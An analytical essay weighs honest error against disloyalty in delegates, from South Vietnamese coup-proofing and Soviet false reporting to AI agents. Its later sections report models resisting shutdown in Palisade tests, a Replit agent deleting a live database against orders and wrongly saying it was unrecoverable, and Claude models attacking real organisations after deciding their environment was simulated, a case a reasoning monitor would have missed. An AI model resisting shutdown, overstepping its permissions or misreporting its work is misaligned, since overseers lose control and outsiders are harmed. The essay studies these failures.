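In 1954 the head of South Vietnam's army boasted that he could start a coup against Ngo Dinh Diem, the country's leader, with a phone call. Diem survived an assassination attempt in 1957, a failed coup in 1960 and the bombing of his palace by two pilots in 1962, before a coup overthrew him in 1963. Nguyen Van Thieu, who was president from 1965, had taken part in coup plots himself.

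According to Talmadge, an army that wants to win wars promotes capable officers, trains them realistically, lets field commanders decide and encourages everyone to share information. South Vietnam generally did the opposite. In 1957 the chief American military adviser complained that it was removing efficient officers from their posts. A South Vietnamese general later said that Thieu kept good men out of leading positions because he feared they would overthrow him.

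Training exercises also worry a ruler who fears coups, because they improve skills that soldiers could use against him and give plotters an excuse to move troops. In the first half of 1969, 66 per cent of the South's manoeuvre battalions did no training.

Diem sent orders from his palace to corps and division commanders, bypassing the general staff. He kept the airborne troops, marines and rangers under separate chains of command, so that he could call on one force if another rebelled. Officers often received orders from several authorities at once. Thieu's government forbade even informal communication between officers.

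Such measures could increase every kind of honest error. An untrained officer whom the president chose because he was harmless is likely to have poor judgment. If he has to wait for decisions from the palace, his orders will be out of date when they arrive. If he has two superiors, he may misread what either of them wants.

The South's 1st Division was an exception. It served near the border with the North, too far from Saigon to be much use in a coup, and Talmadge found that it came to organise itself almost exactly as Northern units did. Iraq provides a comparison over time. War on the Rocks describes the Iraqi army of 1980 as organised by Saddam Hussein to prevent coups and unable to defeat a foreign enemy. Talmadge (2013), in *The Puzzle of Personalist Performance*, found that it fought much better late in the war with Iran, after Saddam came to see the threats differently and changed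 his policies on promotion, training, command and information. The country and its ruler were the same throughout, so neither culture nor the type of regime can easily explain the improvement.

But the 1st Division was also stationed near the enemy, so it had reason to train hard whatever the risk of a coup. American protection gave the rest of the army less reason to improve. Some of the South's commanders skipped training because it didn't interest them, which is disloyalty. James Quinlivan, an earlier scholar of coups, had argued that rulers who fear coups should encourage military expertise, because skilled officers better understand how risky a coup is.

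Even with goal verification, the ruler might still have to trade competence for loyalty if less able delegates are easier to check. The institution in *AGI and Lock-in* would be making this trade if it settled for human-level AI systems.

### False figures from below

Talmadge expects officers to avoid reporting what their superiors do not want to hear when leaders fear a coup. False reporting was also common among Soviet managers, who had a word, *pripiski*, for output they reported but had not produced. Harrison (2010), in *Forging Success*, studied this practice using records of 59 trials from 1946–47 and 88 cases that Communist Party investigators upheld between 1943 and 1962. Where the records give the size of the fraud relative to the plan, it averaged 25 per cent in the trials and 22 per cent in the party investigations.

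On 31 August 1943, a tank factory in Cheliabinsk reported that it had met its monthly quota, although it did not finish the work until 15 September. At the end of September it still had 44 per cent of that month's quota to complete. The provincial party secretary knew this and told the director to catch up by 5 October. On 2 October the factory reported that it had met the quota, and four days later the minister for the tank industry congratulated the director on winning third prize in a national competition. If the minister believed the reports, his mistake was honest. The figures were false from the start rather than out of date, but a loyal official who relies on false figures will go wrong in much the same way.

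Other schemes involved goods that never existed. In 1960 the Ukrainian government was short of potatoes for the industrial east, so it let farms count potatoes as delivered if they promised to ship them in the spring. In the Ovruch district, officials gave farms receipts for 2,000 tons and paid them 340 roubles a ton. A farm that failed to deliver would have to buy the potatoes back at 700 roubles a ton.

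By spring the promised potatoes were gone, and the farms paid 1.4 million roubles to buy back what they had sold for 680,000. On paper, the farms had met their quota and the purchasing office had bought and resold 2,000 tons of potatoes. A loyal planner who used these accounts to estimate how much food the east had received would have overestimated it by 2,000 tons.

Suspicion helps explain why managers did not admit a shortfall. They regularly had to break rules to meet their quotas, and Harrison writes that their superiors often could not tell whether a rule-breaker was loyal or serving himself. A manager who admitted failure invited an inspection that might uncover his other violations, and he could not prove that he had done his best. If the government could have verified his goals, it would have known that the problem lay in his supplies, his skill or the quota, and could have tried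 to fix it.

It could also have done without performance pay, which a delegate who shares the ruler's goals does not need. A factory director who missed his monthly target by one percentage point lost a bonus worth 20 to 50 per cent of his basic salary.

Harrison's evidence, however, fits greed and ambition better than fear of a treason charge. The authorities cracked down hard in 1946–47 and again in 1961, but were usually lenient. Four out of five party investigations ended in reassignment or a lighter penalty, and investigators considered prosecution in only about one in seven. Verifying managers would still have stopped them from cheating for money, so the officials above them would have had better figures. But the government would have had to verify local party leaders too, since they often helped hide the fraud.

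### Byng and the Shakhty engineers

In 1756 the British government sent Admiral John Byng with ten ships of the line to save Minorca from the French. He fought an indecisive battle in May, consulted his officers and sailed back to Gibraltar. The garrison on Minorca surrendered at the end of June, and crowds in England burned effigies of Byng.

The court martial cleared Byng of cowardice and disaffection but convicted him of failing to do his utmost. The article of war covering this offence made death mandatory, whether the cause was cowardice, negligence or disaffection. The judges asked for mercy, but George II refused, and marines shot Byng on 14 March 1757.

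One reason to punish negligence as harshly as disloyalty is that a court can rarely tell a careless officer from a traitor, though Parliament may simply have wanted officers to fight harder. Admiral Byng's judges found that he was negligent rather than disloyal, but the law still required them to sentence him to death. Parliament allowed lighter sentences from 1779.

An earlier trial may have contributed to Byng's failure. He had sat on the court martial of Admiral Thomas Mathews, whom the navy dismissed for attacking the French and Spanish off Toulon in 1744 before his ships were in proper formation. Off Minorca, Byng's flag captain suggested leaving the line to reach the French sooner. Byng refused and mentioned what had happened to Mathews. While he kept his formation, the ships at the front fought without his help.

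If Byng was protecting himself, he was being disloyal. But he may have concluded from the trial that the navy wanted its admirals to keep the line whatever happened, in which case he misread his instructions.

The naval historian N. A. M. Rodger argues that Byng's execution made later British officers more aggressive, which helped the navy win battles. His argument is a serious objection to the idea that punishing honest failure only makes things worse. But an officer who has learned never to withdraw will also fight on when the ruler would want him to save his ships.

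In 1928 the Soviet government tried 53 engineers and managers from coal mines in and around Shakhty, a town in southern Russia. Prosecutors blamed them for accidents, damaged machinery and wasteful purchases, and accused them of sabotaging the mines on behalf of the former owners and foreign powers. The evidence consisted mainly of confessions. The court sentenced eleven to death, and the government executed five of them. Historians generally believe the conspiracy was invented. The accidents and waste were real, but honest error could have caused them.

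After the trial, any engineer whose decision turned out badly could expect to be called a saboteur, so it was safer to wait for written orders and not object to overambitious plans. According to Harrison, the economist Stanislav Strumilin, who helped draft the first five-year plan, joked that it was better to stand up for high growth rates than to sit in jail for low ones. A planner who raises a target to stay out of prison is disloyal by the substitution test, but a loyal factory director who believes the target and builds a plant for coal that never arrives has made an honest error. By June 1931 Stalin was telling industrial managers that it would be stupid to treat almost every engineer of the old school as an undetected criminal.

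Reading the engineers' goals would have helped a ruler who wanted to know why the mines were failing, but Stalin may have preferred someone to blame. Some of the older engineers disliked the Bolsheviks, so an accurate examination might have shown that their goals differed from Stalin's even if they had never damaged a mine. If he had dismissed everyone who failed such a test, he would have lost people who knew how to run the mines.

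### When the ruler is sure of loyalty

Officials also hide mistakes to protect their careers, or because they are ashamed. An AI delegate whose goals match the ruler's exactly would not hide mistakes for these reasons, because it would care about its reputation only as far as the ruler did. But a ruler who can read human officials' goals cannot necessarily change them. Nearly all officials want to keep their posts and look competent, and he could hardly dismiss them all. He could promise not to punish those who admit honest mistakes, but they would believe him only if he kept the promise even when a mistake did serious harm.

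A ruler who is sure of a delegate's loyalty may still punish him, as Byng's case shows. Punishment is not needed to make other delegates more careful once they share the ruler's goals, and a ruler can remove an incompetent admiral without shooting him. But a government may also punish a delegate to deflect blame from itself. The ministers who sent Byng to Minorca had acted late and given him undermanned ships.

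Some rulers do not want to hear bad news from anybody. In December 1958 Nikita Khrushchev launched a campaign to match American meat consumption per head by 1965, which required annual deliveries to rise from 8 million tons to more than 20 million. Aleksei Larionov, the party leader in Riazan province, promised enormous increases, and Khrushchev publicly endorsed his promises. Farms slaughtered huge numbers of animals, including horses, and officials counted the same meat more than once as it passed between provinces. Larionov shot himself, and in January 1961 the fraud became a national scandal.

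Harrison argues that the outcome could have been worse if Larionov had slaughtered more animals and cheated less, because the province would have had even fewer animals left. The best response to an impossible plan is to change it, but Soviet leaders found it hard to admit that a plan was a mistake. A delegate who wanted exactly what the ruler wanted, and knew that the ruler would not change the plan, might therefore decide that lying was the least harmful choice. Checking his goals would reveal nothing wrong with his motives, but his figures would mislead every loyal official who used them.

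In practice, a ruler's suspicion of disloyalty is hard to separate from his dislike of bad news. If Mao had had proof that Peng Dehuai was loyal, he might have considered Peng's letter more fairly, or he might have found another reason to reject it.

### An illustrative calculation

Suppose a governor sets the grain tax using reports from his districts, and his losses have the causes listed in the table. "Wrong reports" covers both lies and miscounts by honest clerks. The numbers are invented, and the errors are independent.

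| Cause of loss | Before verification | Governor's own disloyalty removed | All delegates verified and suspicion gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disloyalty (*b*²) | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Stale information | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Wrong reports | 9 | 9 | 3 |
| Misread instructions | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Poor judgment | 12 | 12 | 8 |
| Total | 40 | 31 | 21 |

Removing the governor's own disloyalty reduces the loss by 9 units. Verifying everyone reduces it by another 10, because the districts stop lying and the ruler can appoint a more capable governor who is not afraid to decide. A ruler who counted only the first reduction would underestimate the benefit by more than half. Even so, 21 of the original 40 units remain, and the typical miss falls from 6.3 sacks to 4.6. Giving the governor more discretion could also reduce the loss from stale information, which the table holds constant.

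The benefit could be larger, because lies do not usually average out. If inflated harvest reports led the governor to demand three sacks too many, and his own greed added three more, the loss would be (3 + 3)² = 36 units, twice the combined loss if the two errors occurred separately. Verifying only the governor would remove 27 units, and verifying the districts as well would remove the other 9.

The indirect saving could also be much smaller. Suppose the ruler verifies everyone's goals but still punishes people who bring him bad news and gives the best posts to his friends. If wrong reports then caused a loss of 8 units instead of 3, and poor judgment a loss of 11 instead of 8, the total in the table's last column would be 29, and the indirect saving would shrink from 10 units to 2.

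## AI agents that fail while trying to comply

An AI agent is a system, usually a language model with access to tools, that works through a task in many steps with little supervision. An investigator who has the record of an agent's run can return the agent to the moment before a decision, change something it has read, and run it again hundreds of times to see whether it decides differently. Historians cannot run such a test to find out whether a clearer order to Lord Lucan would have prevented the Charge of the Light Brigade.

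The substitution test would require changing only the agent's goals, and nobody yet knows how to do that cleanly. Investigators instead tend to leave the goals alone and correct the agent's instructions or evidence. If the failure then disappears, better information would have been enough to prevent it. This is good evidence of honest error but not proof, because better goals might also have been enough. They were enough for the collector whose shortfall came partly from a bribe and partly from an old register.

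### Models that resisted shutdown

Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems, asked language models to solve a series of maths problems. Partway through, the models received a warning that asking for the next problem would shut them down. Some interfered with the shutdown and carried on. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) reports that Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade tested thirteen models. The three most capable (OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, and xAI's Grok 4) resisted shutdown in 88 to 95 per cent of runs.

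In 2025 Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind built a similar test to find out why Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did this. They counted a run as compliant only if the model immediately asked for the next problem, whereas Palisade counted a run as resistance only if the model's interference succeeded. They ran each version of the test 1,000 times.

| Instructions and timing | Complied at once |
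|---|---|
| No mention of shutdown before the message appeared | 7% |
| A shutdown message may appear, and the model must comply | 84% |
| Allowing shutdown takes precedence over every other instruction | 100% |
| The same, but shutdown also means deletion and replacement by a newer model | 100% |
| Shutdown request arrives only after the model has finished the problems | 100% |

A model that wanted to survive would have had the most reason to resist when shutdown meant deletion. Rajamanoharan and Nanda concluded that ambiguous instructions explained the resistance better than a drive to survive. The user had asked the model both to finish the problems and to let itself be shut down, without saying which mattered more. In 89 per cent of the failures that followed an advance warning, the model considered in its written reasoning whether the shutdown message was part of the puzzle. The clearer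 instructions also eliminated resistance in o3 and another OpenAI model, o4-mini, over 500 runs.

A Palisade researcher replied that the organisation had never claimed the models wanted to survive, and agreed that they resisted largely to finish the task. But he disputed that clear instructions always worked. In Thorstad's account, telling the models to comply reduced resistance to 0 per cent in GPT-5 and 2 per cent in o3, but only to 72 per cent in Grok 4. Adding that Grok 4 should comply even if this interfered with its task lowered the figure only to 67 per cent. It fell to 2 per cent when the prompt gave shutdown priority over any other instruction.

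Rajamanoharan and Nanda tried Palisade's prompts in their test and found them less effective than their own prompts. They took this as further evidence that the models were sensitive to wording. The Palisade researcher thought this explained little, because anyone who tries enough prompts can find one that removes a particular behaviour.

Gemini's failures look like misread instructions. If the user wanted shutdown to come first, a model that shared that goal but mistook the shutdown message for part of the puzzle would also have resisted. Misreading is a less convincing explanation for Grok 4, which kept going in two thirds of runs after an instruction that covered this exact conflict. It may have given more weight to finishing the task than the user did, which would make it disloyal in the same way as the governor who hanged the rioters.

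The experiments also don't rule out a weak preference for survival, as Rajamanoharan and Nanda accept. A model with that preference and a stronger one for obeying clear orders would produce the same results as in the table. Thorstad adds that Palisade studied a single task in which no significant harm was possible, and that the problem came mostly from one of the thirteen models.

### What goes wrong in teams of agents

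Some systems divide a task among several agents, for example by having one write a program and another test it. In 2025 Mert Cemri, Melissa Pan and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, published a taxonomy of how such systems fail. Six experts read records of more than 150 runs, described what had gone wrong in each, and grouped these descriptions into 14 kinds of failure. Three of them then labelled a sample of runs independently, discussed their disagreements and revised the definitions until they largely agreed. Their final score on Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement by chance and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.88. To label further runs, the researchers gave an existing model the definitions and some examples, and its kappa with the experts was 0.77.

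About 42 per cent of the failures concerned specification, such as straying from the task, repeating finished steps or losing track of the earlier conversation. Another 37 per cent concerned coordination, such as ignoring another agent's message or guessing what an unclear request meant instead of asking. The other 21 per cent concerned checking, such as stopping too early or approving work that was wrong.

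This list includes all three forms of honest error. An agent that has lost the latest part of the conversation is working from stale information, one that guesses at an unclear request may misread it, and one that can see the program and still approves an obvious fault shows poor judgment. But the percentages for specification, coordination and checking do not show how common each form is, because the taxonomy sorts failures by what went wrong in the system. An agent that departs from its task may have misunderstood it or pursued a different goal. If the task description was bad, the ruler made the error. The experts were also not trying to detect bad aims, so the absence of a category for disloyalty is weak evidence that none occurred.

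The labels given to failures are uncertain. *MAESTRO* (2026), a set of tools for testing multi-agent systems, gave three additional language models the same final answers together with the correct ones, and the models sometimes disagreed about the detailed cause of a failure. Failed runs also often finish without an error message. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) sorted 3,211 failed runs under 26 detailed labels. A sample of 50 runs was enough to find all the broad categories, but only about four fifths of the detailed labels. Misreading a tool's output was among the rarest labels, so a developer who studied a few dozen failures could easily conclude that it never happened.

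### A deleted database

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, an American software investor, was building an application with Replit's coding agent. By his account, he had told the agent to make no further changes without permission, but it deleted a live database with records of more than 1,200 executives. It then told him that he could not restore the data, but he was able to recover it.

When Lemkin asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had panicked after seeing empty results. This is weak evidence of why it acted, since a language model can produce a plausible explanation whether or not it is true. The result of the substitution test depends on the real cause. If the agent had lost track of the freeze, or thought the command was harmless, it would have deleted the data even if it had shared all of Lemkin's goals. If it remembered the freeze but cared more about getting the application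 to work, it was disloyal. Lemkin's account doesn't show which of these happened, because nobody reran the decision with a reminder of the freeze just before it.

### Break-ins during Anthropic's tests

A year later Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that three Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations. A more detailed study in September, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), added a fourth incident. All four happened in tests of hacking ability. Each model received a fictional scenario and had to break into a target machine to retrieve a hidden piece of information.

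The prompts stated that the model had no internet access, but Anthropic and the outside company that built the tests had misunderstood each other and left a connection open. The prompts also didn't specify which systems the model was allowed to attack. Each failure was therefore partly the ruler's error, and Anthropic believes none of the incidents would have happened if the tests had been isolated as intended.

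In one test, the fictional target had the same name as a real company. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 could not reach the simulated target, found the real company online and attacked it. It downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. In all four runs, the model eventually recognised that the company was real, but it did not stop. It generally assumed that the company was part of the exercise because the names matched and it could reach the company's systems from the test.

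Opus 4.7 attacked the company at least partly because it misread an instruction. A model with Anthropic's goals that was certain the company had agreed to take part would have attacked it too. When Anthropic reran parts of the record with added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, Opus 4.7 went ahead significantly less often. But in the original runs it almost never checked whether the company had agreed. That was poor judgment if checking did not occur to it, or disloyalty if it did not much care whether it harmed an outsider. The reruns do not rule out disloyalty.

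An unreleased research model spent a long time testing whether it had reached the real internet, and wrongly concluded that it was in a replica. It broke into a company's system, realised that the system was unrelated to the exercise, and stopped. This looks like the clearest honest error of the four, because the model stopped as soon as its belief changed. However, it continued the attack in most of Anthropic's reruns, so it may have stopped by luck. If it also realised in those reruns that the system was unrelated, a false belief was not the only cause.

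The fourth incident, in January 2026, involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. According to SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models’ ‘biased reasoning’*, the model accidentally made its own target unreachable and then tried eight times to end the task, but the test gave it no working way to do so. It looked for other ways to finish, broke into an outsider's machine, changed settings there and read one person's private information. When questioned later, it always described the machine as part of the exercise. In CBS News' *Another Anthropic model gained access to the open internet, company says*, Justin Cappos, a computer scientist at New York University, said the model was fundamentally confused about what was happening.

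Opus 4.6's attempts to leave are evidence that it was not determined to finish no matter what. If it really believed that the machine was part of the exercise, the break-in was an honest mistake, because a model with Anthropic's goals and the same belief would have had no reason to hold back. But Anthropic has done only a preliminary investigation of this incident, and the evidence for the belief comes mostly from what the model wrote.

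### What Mythos 5 believed

Claude Mythos 5 is the hardest of the four to classify. It published harmful software in a public registry, and 15 outside systems installed it within about an hour. The model then used credentials from one of those systems to enter a security company's database. Early in the run, it had reasoned that publishing the software would be a real and unacceptable attack if the internet was real, but it then decided that the internet was simulated.

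Stale information may have contributed to this. A language model learns most of what it knows in training, which ends before it is deployed. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5 did not recognise the organisations vouching for the security of its connections, and treated the date on the systems, 2026, as evidence that somebody had staged them. The organisations and the date were both genuine, but the model took them for a deception, as Onoda did with the leaflets.

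In July Anthropic accepted Claude's account that it had attacked real systems because it believed they were simulated, and called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. In September Anthropic withdrew this diagnosis and wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about the model's beliefs based on the model's own statements.

Anthropic's researchers showed individual pieces of evidence from the run to fresh copies of Mythos 5, which judged that 79 per cent of the pieces probably came from real systems. During the run, Mythos 5 clearly recognised such evidence as real in about 1 per cent of its actions. The model could therefore read the evidence correctly, but something about its situation during the run kept it from doing so.

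They also paused copies of the run at many points to ask the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Soon after the model committed to publishing the software, it acknowledged this possibility in up to 88 per cent of its answers. By the time it published, the figure was close to zero. The figure later rose to between 30 and 40 per cent, after the system condensed the model's record of its earlier work. An earlier condensation had been followed by a fall, so shortening the record did not reliably correct the belief.

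The strongest evidence against an innocent mistake comes from reruns in which the researchers added signs that the internet was real to what the model saw, just before it committed to the plan. The model then wrote that the internet might be real in about 88 per cent of reruns, up from about 11 per cent without the added signs, but it took the next step towards the attack about 45 per cent of the time either way. If the model had been acting on a false belief, weakening that belief should have changed its behaviour more.

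However, when the researchers added a line clearly stating that the system was live and on the public internet, the model never continued by the original route. In 22 per cent of these reruns, it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing. A model indifferent to real harm would have had no reason to stop or to look for a simulation. Mythos 5 seems to have cared about such harm but given too little weight to the chance of it.

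A simple calculation shows what weight would have been needed. Suppose that completing the exercise is worth 1 unit, attacking a real company costs *H* units, and *p* is the chance that the target is real. An agent should continue only if

(1 − *p*) > *pH*.

In one interrupted rerun, the researchers asked Mythos 5 for *p*, and it answered 5 per cent. At that figure, it should continue only if a real attack is less than 19 times as bad as an unfinished exercise. When they asked why it was continuing, it lowered its estimate to 1 or 2 per cent at most. Even at 1 per cent, a real attack would have to be less than 99 times as bad, and Anthropic would surely have considered it worse than that.

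So even if Mythos 5 believed its estimates, an agent with Anthropic's goals would have stopped to check. The failure therefore counts as disloyalty under the substitution test, unless the model cared enough about the harm but failed to work out what a 5 per cent risk implied, which would be poor judgment. The estimates are not very reliable, though. The model defended them by pointing out that its next step was only preparation. They also varied with how the researchers asked, and the model was about twice as likely to acknowledge possible harm when the researchers described its answer as a private note.

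The two versions of the substitution test may give different results here, as they did for the general who longed to be home before winter. Better goals might have changed little once Mythos 5 had convinced itself that everything was simulated, but they might have led it to read the evidence differently if it had had them from the start. Anthropic calls the way the model convinced itself "biased reasoning" and counts it as misalignment, along with the recklessness of pursuing a task despite possible harm. It did not find that the model was knowingly lying or had any aim beyond the exercise.

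This makes it harder to verify an agent's goals by reading its reasoning. Anthropic tested a new automated monitor that looks for sabotage and extreme recklessness in models' written reasoning. The monitor would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led it to classify the environment as simulated. Methods that examine a model's internal activity gave weak evidence that the model was sometimes less confident than it claimed, but these methods can produce made-up explanations.

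### Restoring what the agent has lost

A post on the forum LessWrong in 2026 proposed a more systematic way to find the cause of such failures. It was a response to Anthropic's "Hot Mess" measurements, which found that models' errors become less consistent as they reason for longer. The post argued that this inconsistency could have three causes, and suggested separating them as follows:

1. Return to a failure and restore the relevant information just before the decision. If the agent now behaves well, it had lost that information during the task.
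2. If it still fails, give it a way to ask for more information before it acts. If it asks and then avoids the harm, it had failed to look for something it needed.
3. Treat whatever still fails as a fault in the agent's values.

For Lemkin's database, the first step would be to remind the agent of the freeze immediately before it deleted anything. The second would be to let the agent ask what the command would do, or whether Lemkin wanted it run. The post predicted that the first step would correct most failures and that failures caused by bad values would be the rarest.

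Nobody appears to have run the whole procedure. The closest attempt is an experiment in Anthropic's September assessment, in which researchers inserted a message to tell Mythos 5 that only the systems named in its task were in scope. The model stopped immediately in 90 per cent of reruns when this message was the last thing it had read, but stopped in only 40 per cent when it had taken three more turns since reading it. The researchers suspect a "momentum effect", in which the model continues a course of action mainly because it has already started it.

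This resembles the first step but does not quite match it, because the original prompt had never stated which systems were in scope, so the message gave the model a new instruction instead of restoring a lost one. Loss of information also does not easily explain the 40 per cent figure, since the message was only three turns old. The model could still read it but gave it less weight. The experiment did not include the second step, which might have helped Opus 4.6, since it had tried eight times to leave and had nobody to ask.

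The diagnostic does not account for poor judgment. Suppose an agent knows about the freeze, is free to ask questions and wants exactly what Lemkin wants, but wrongly concludes that the command will affect only a test copy. It would fail the first two steps, and a ruler following the procedure would blame its values at the third. The ruler would then replace a loyal but clumsy delegate and might expect a successor with the same abilities and supposedly better goals to do better.

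The first step can also make disloyalty look like forgetfulness. A reminder just before a forbidden act suggests that somebody is watching, so an agent with bad aims might stop for that reason alone. One could check by inserting an unrelated message of similar length in another set of reruns. If that stopped the agent just as often, the missing information was probably not the cause.

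## Whether many loyal copies would correct one another's mistakes

A mistaken agent does less harm if other agents catch the mistake in time. The lock-in argument assumes that an institution would notice and correct its AI delegates' accidental mistakes. Suppose a thousand loyal copies of one system each estimate how much grain a province can spare, and the institution takes the average. This protects the province only if four conditions hold. The copies' errors must be mostly independent, so that high estimates cancel low ones. If the average is still wrong, somebody must notice. The institution must then be able to undo the damage, and it must learn enough to avoid the same mistake next year.

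### How far averaging helps

Suppose each copy's error averages zero and has variance σ², and the errors of any two copies have correlation ρ, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they are always the same. The variance of the sum of *n* errors consists of *n* variances of σ² and *n*(*n* − 1) covariances of ρσ². Dividing by *n*² gives the variance of the average:

σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/*n*]

Adding copies shrinks the second term but not the first. With ρ = 0.6, a thousand copies still leave 60 per cent of a single copy's variance, and the typical error falls by less than a quarter. With ρ = 0, it would fall by 97 per cent. No number of copies can do better than 1/ρ independent ones, which is about 1.7 when ρ = 0.6.

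Voting is similarly limited when copies share mistakes. *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026) models this by assuming that the agents are either all right or all wrong together with probability ρ, and otherwise decide independently. If each copy is right 70 per cent of the time and ρ = 0.6, the majority of 101 copies will be right about 82 per cent of the time. If the copies always decided independently, the majority would be wrong less than once in 10,000 votes.

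*AGI and Lock-in* describes how digital error correction can repeat a calculation on separate pieces of hardware and keep the most common result. This makes random errors extremely rare if the hardware faults are independent. According to the paper, that is true of small hardware errors but not of a meteor that hits the whole computer. A false belief in the system that the institution copies is more like the meteor, because it affects every copy, and error correction would preserve it perfectly.

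### How often AI systems err alike

Nobody can yet measure ρ for loyal, human-level delegates, but researchers have measured how often the errors of current language models coincide. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, against 33 per cent by chance. In a second set, of 349 models and 12,032 questions, the figure was 42 per cent, against 13 per cent by chance. Models from the same company or with the same underlying architecture agreed on wrong answers more often. So did more accurate models, even those from different companies and with different architectures.

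These percentages are not values of ρ, because they don't account for how often two models are both wrong. Some agreement would also occur if one wrong option was especially tempting, or if the official answer was wrong. A tempting wrong answer is a problem for a ruler who relies on several models, but a faulty answer key only makes the models look worse than they are.

Later studies measured the correlation between models' errors directly. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven developers whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The answer most of 100 people had given counted as correct. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so together they were equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. Their majority was right 72.0 per cent of the time, barely more than the best single model's 71.8 per cent.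 In a simulation of independent judges with the same error rates, the majority was right about 94 per cent of the time. Even when all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9 per cent of the time.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found a higher correlation, 0.77, between the forecasting errors of models from three leading companies. It gives 0.1 to 0.3 as the usual range for human forecasters. *Hidden Clones* (2026) tested 17 models that answer questions about images, and found correlations of 0.67 within a model family and 0.53 between families. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84 per cent of questions, while the best model alone was right on 91 per cent. At least one model was right on 98 per cent of them, but the vote gave no way to tell which one.

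The evidence closest to the lock-in proposal concerns copies of a single model. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, collected 2.5 million answers from 15 models to 529 questions about quantities that people can only estimate, such as how much coffee a conference drank. They measured errors in orders of magnitude, so an estimate ten times too high had an error of 1. The errors of two copies of the same model had a correlation of 0.91, compared with 0.59 for two different models. Averaging the answers of 30 copies reduced the error by a median of only 1.7 per cent. If the errors had been as large but each copy had been equally likely to guess too high or too low, independently of the others, the reduction would have been at least 74 per cent.

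| Study | Whose errors | Correlation (ρ) | Most independent votes that any number could be worth (1/ρ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Oracle's Fingerprint* | Human forecasters | 0.1–0.3 | 3.3–10 |
| Kohli | Nine models judging sentences | 0.39 | 2.6 |
| *Hidden Clones* | Image models from different families | 0.53 | 1.9 |
| Fortuna and Bertalanič | Different models estimating quantities | 0.59 | 1.7 |
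| *Hidden Clones* | Image models from the same family | 0.67 | 1.5 |
| *The Oracle's Fingerprint* | Three models forecasting events | 0.77 | 1.3 |
| Fortuna and Bertalanič | Copies of one model estimating quantities | 0.91 | 1.1 |

The correlations depend on the questions as well as the models. If some questions are much harder than others, the models will tend to fail on the same ones, and ρ will be high even if they have little else in common. Kohli tried to separate this effect and found that shared difficulty explained only 7 per cent of the gap between the actual panel and the simulated one, or about 14 per cent with a finer measure of difficulty. Fortuna and Bertalanič tested only fairly small models, with extended reasoning turned off. Better models would make fewer mistakes, but the finding that more accurate models make the same mistakes more often suggests that those that remain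 might be harder to catch by comparing answers.

### Resetting every delegate to one template

A human ruler's governors grew up in different places and learned from different teachers, so they are likely to have different blind spots. AI delegates that the institution keeps resetting to one trusted template would have the same training and memories. Each reset would erase what they had learned on the job, which might have led some of them to doubt a false belief.

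A higher ρ does not by itself mean that the group performs worse. Suppose each delegate's error has a variance of 10 units, 6 from errors that all the delegates share and 4 from individual errors, so ρ = 0.6. If resets remove 3 of the individual units, each delegate becomes more reliable and ρ rises to 0.86, but the average of many delegates still has a variance of about 6. If the resets also erase experience that had been correcting the shared errors, those might grow from 6 units to 9. A single delegate's variance would again be 10, but averaging would now remove only 1 unit instead of 4.

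The lock-in paper's best safeguard against shared error is to give each copy a different summary of the situation before the copies discuss what to do. Suppose 4 of the 6 units of shared error come from a misleading summary and 2 from the template. If each copy's summary has different, unrelated flaws, the 4 units become individual errors that averaging can remove, leaving only the template's 2. But if all the summaries draw on the same false harvest report, rewriting them will not help.

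Discussion alone seems to do little to correct the mistakes that copies share. Fortuna and Bertalanič let teams of five copies see one another's answers and revise their own twice. Disagreement within the teams fell by 93 per cent, but the error that the copies shared hardly changed. In a second experiment, copies that revised their answers without seeing anyone else's improved at least as much as copies that saw them. A ruler watching such a debate might wrongly take the delegates' growing agreement as a sign that their answer was right.

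Raising the setting that controls the copies' randomness did not help much either. It quadrupled the scatter in their answers but changed the team's error by about 1 per cent at most. Giving each agent a different method for breaking down the problem reduced the error by 4.6 per cent, but this could have been chance, since the researchers tested several such changes.

An institution could also use several different templates. Teams of five different models with similar accuracy made errors 6.6 per cent smaller than teams made up of copies of just one of those models. But none of the 4,928 combinations that Fortuna and Bertalanič tried did significantly better than a team of copies of the most accurate model. A mixed team might do better if an institution deliberately trained equally good systems to think differently. It would have to verify each template's goals separately, but the institution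 in the lock-in argument can spend as much as it likes on this.

### How much of the error is scatter

The benefit of voting depends on how much of the error differs from one attempt to the next. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, usually gave a model the same task at least 30 times and divided its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one, and variance measures how much its answers differ from their average. All of a model's error is bias if it chooses the same wrong option every time, and more of the error is variance if its choices keep changing. The researchers call the share of error that comes from variance "error incoherence".

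The researchers tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Alibaba's Qwen3 family on science and general-knowledge questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. Variance made up a larger share of the models' error on tasks where they reasoned longer or took more actions. Harder tasks usually take longer, so the researchers also compared longer and shorter attempts at the same task. The longer attempts were about as accurate, but variance made up a larger share of their error.

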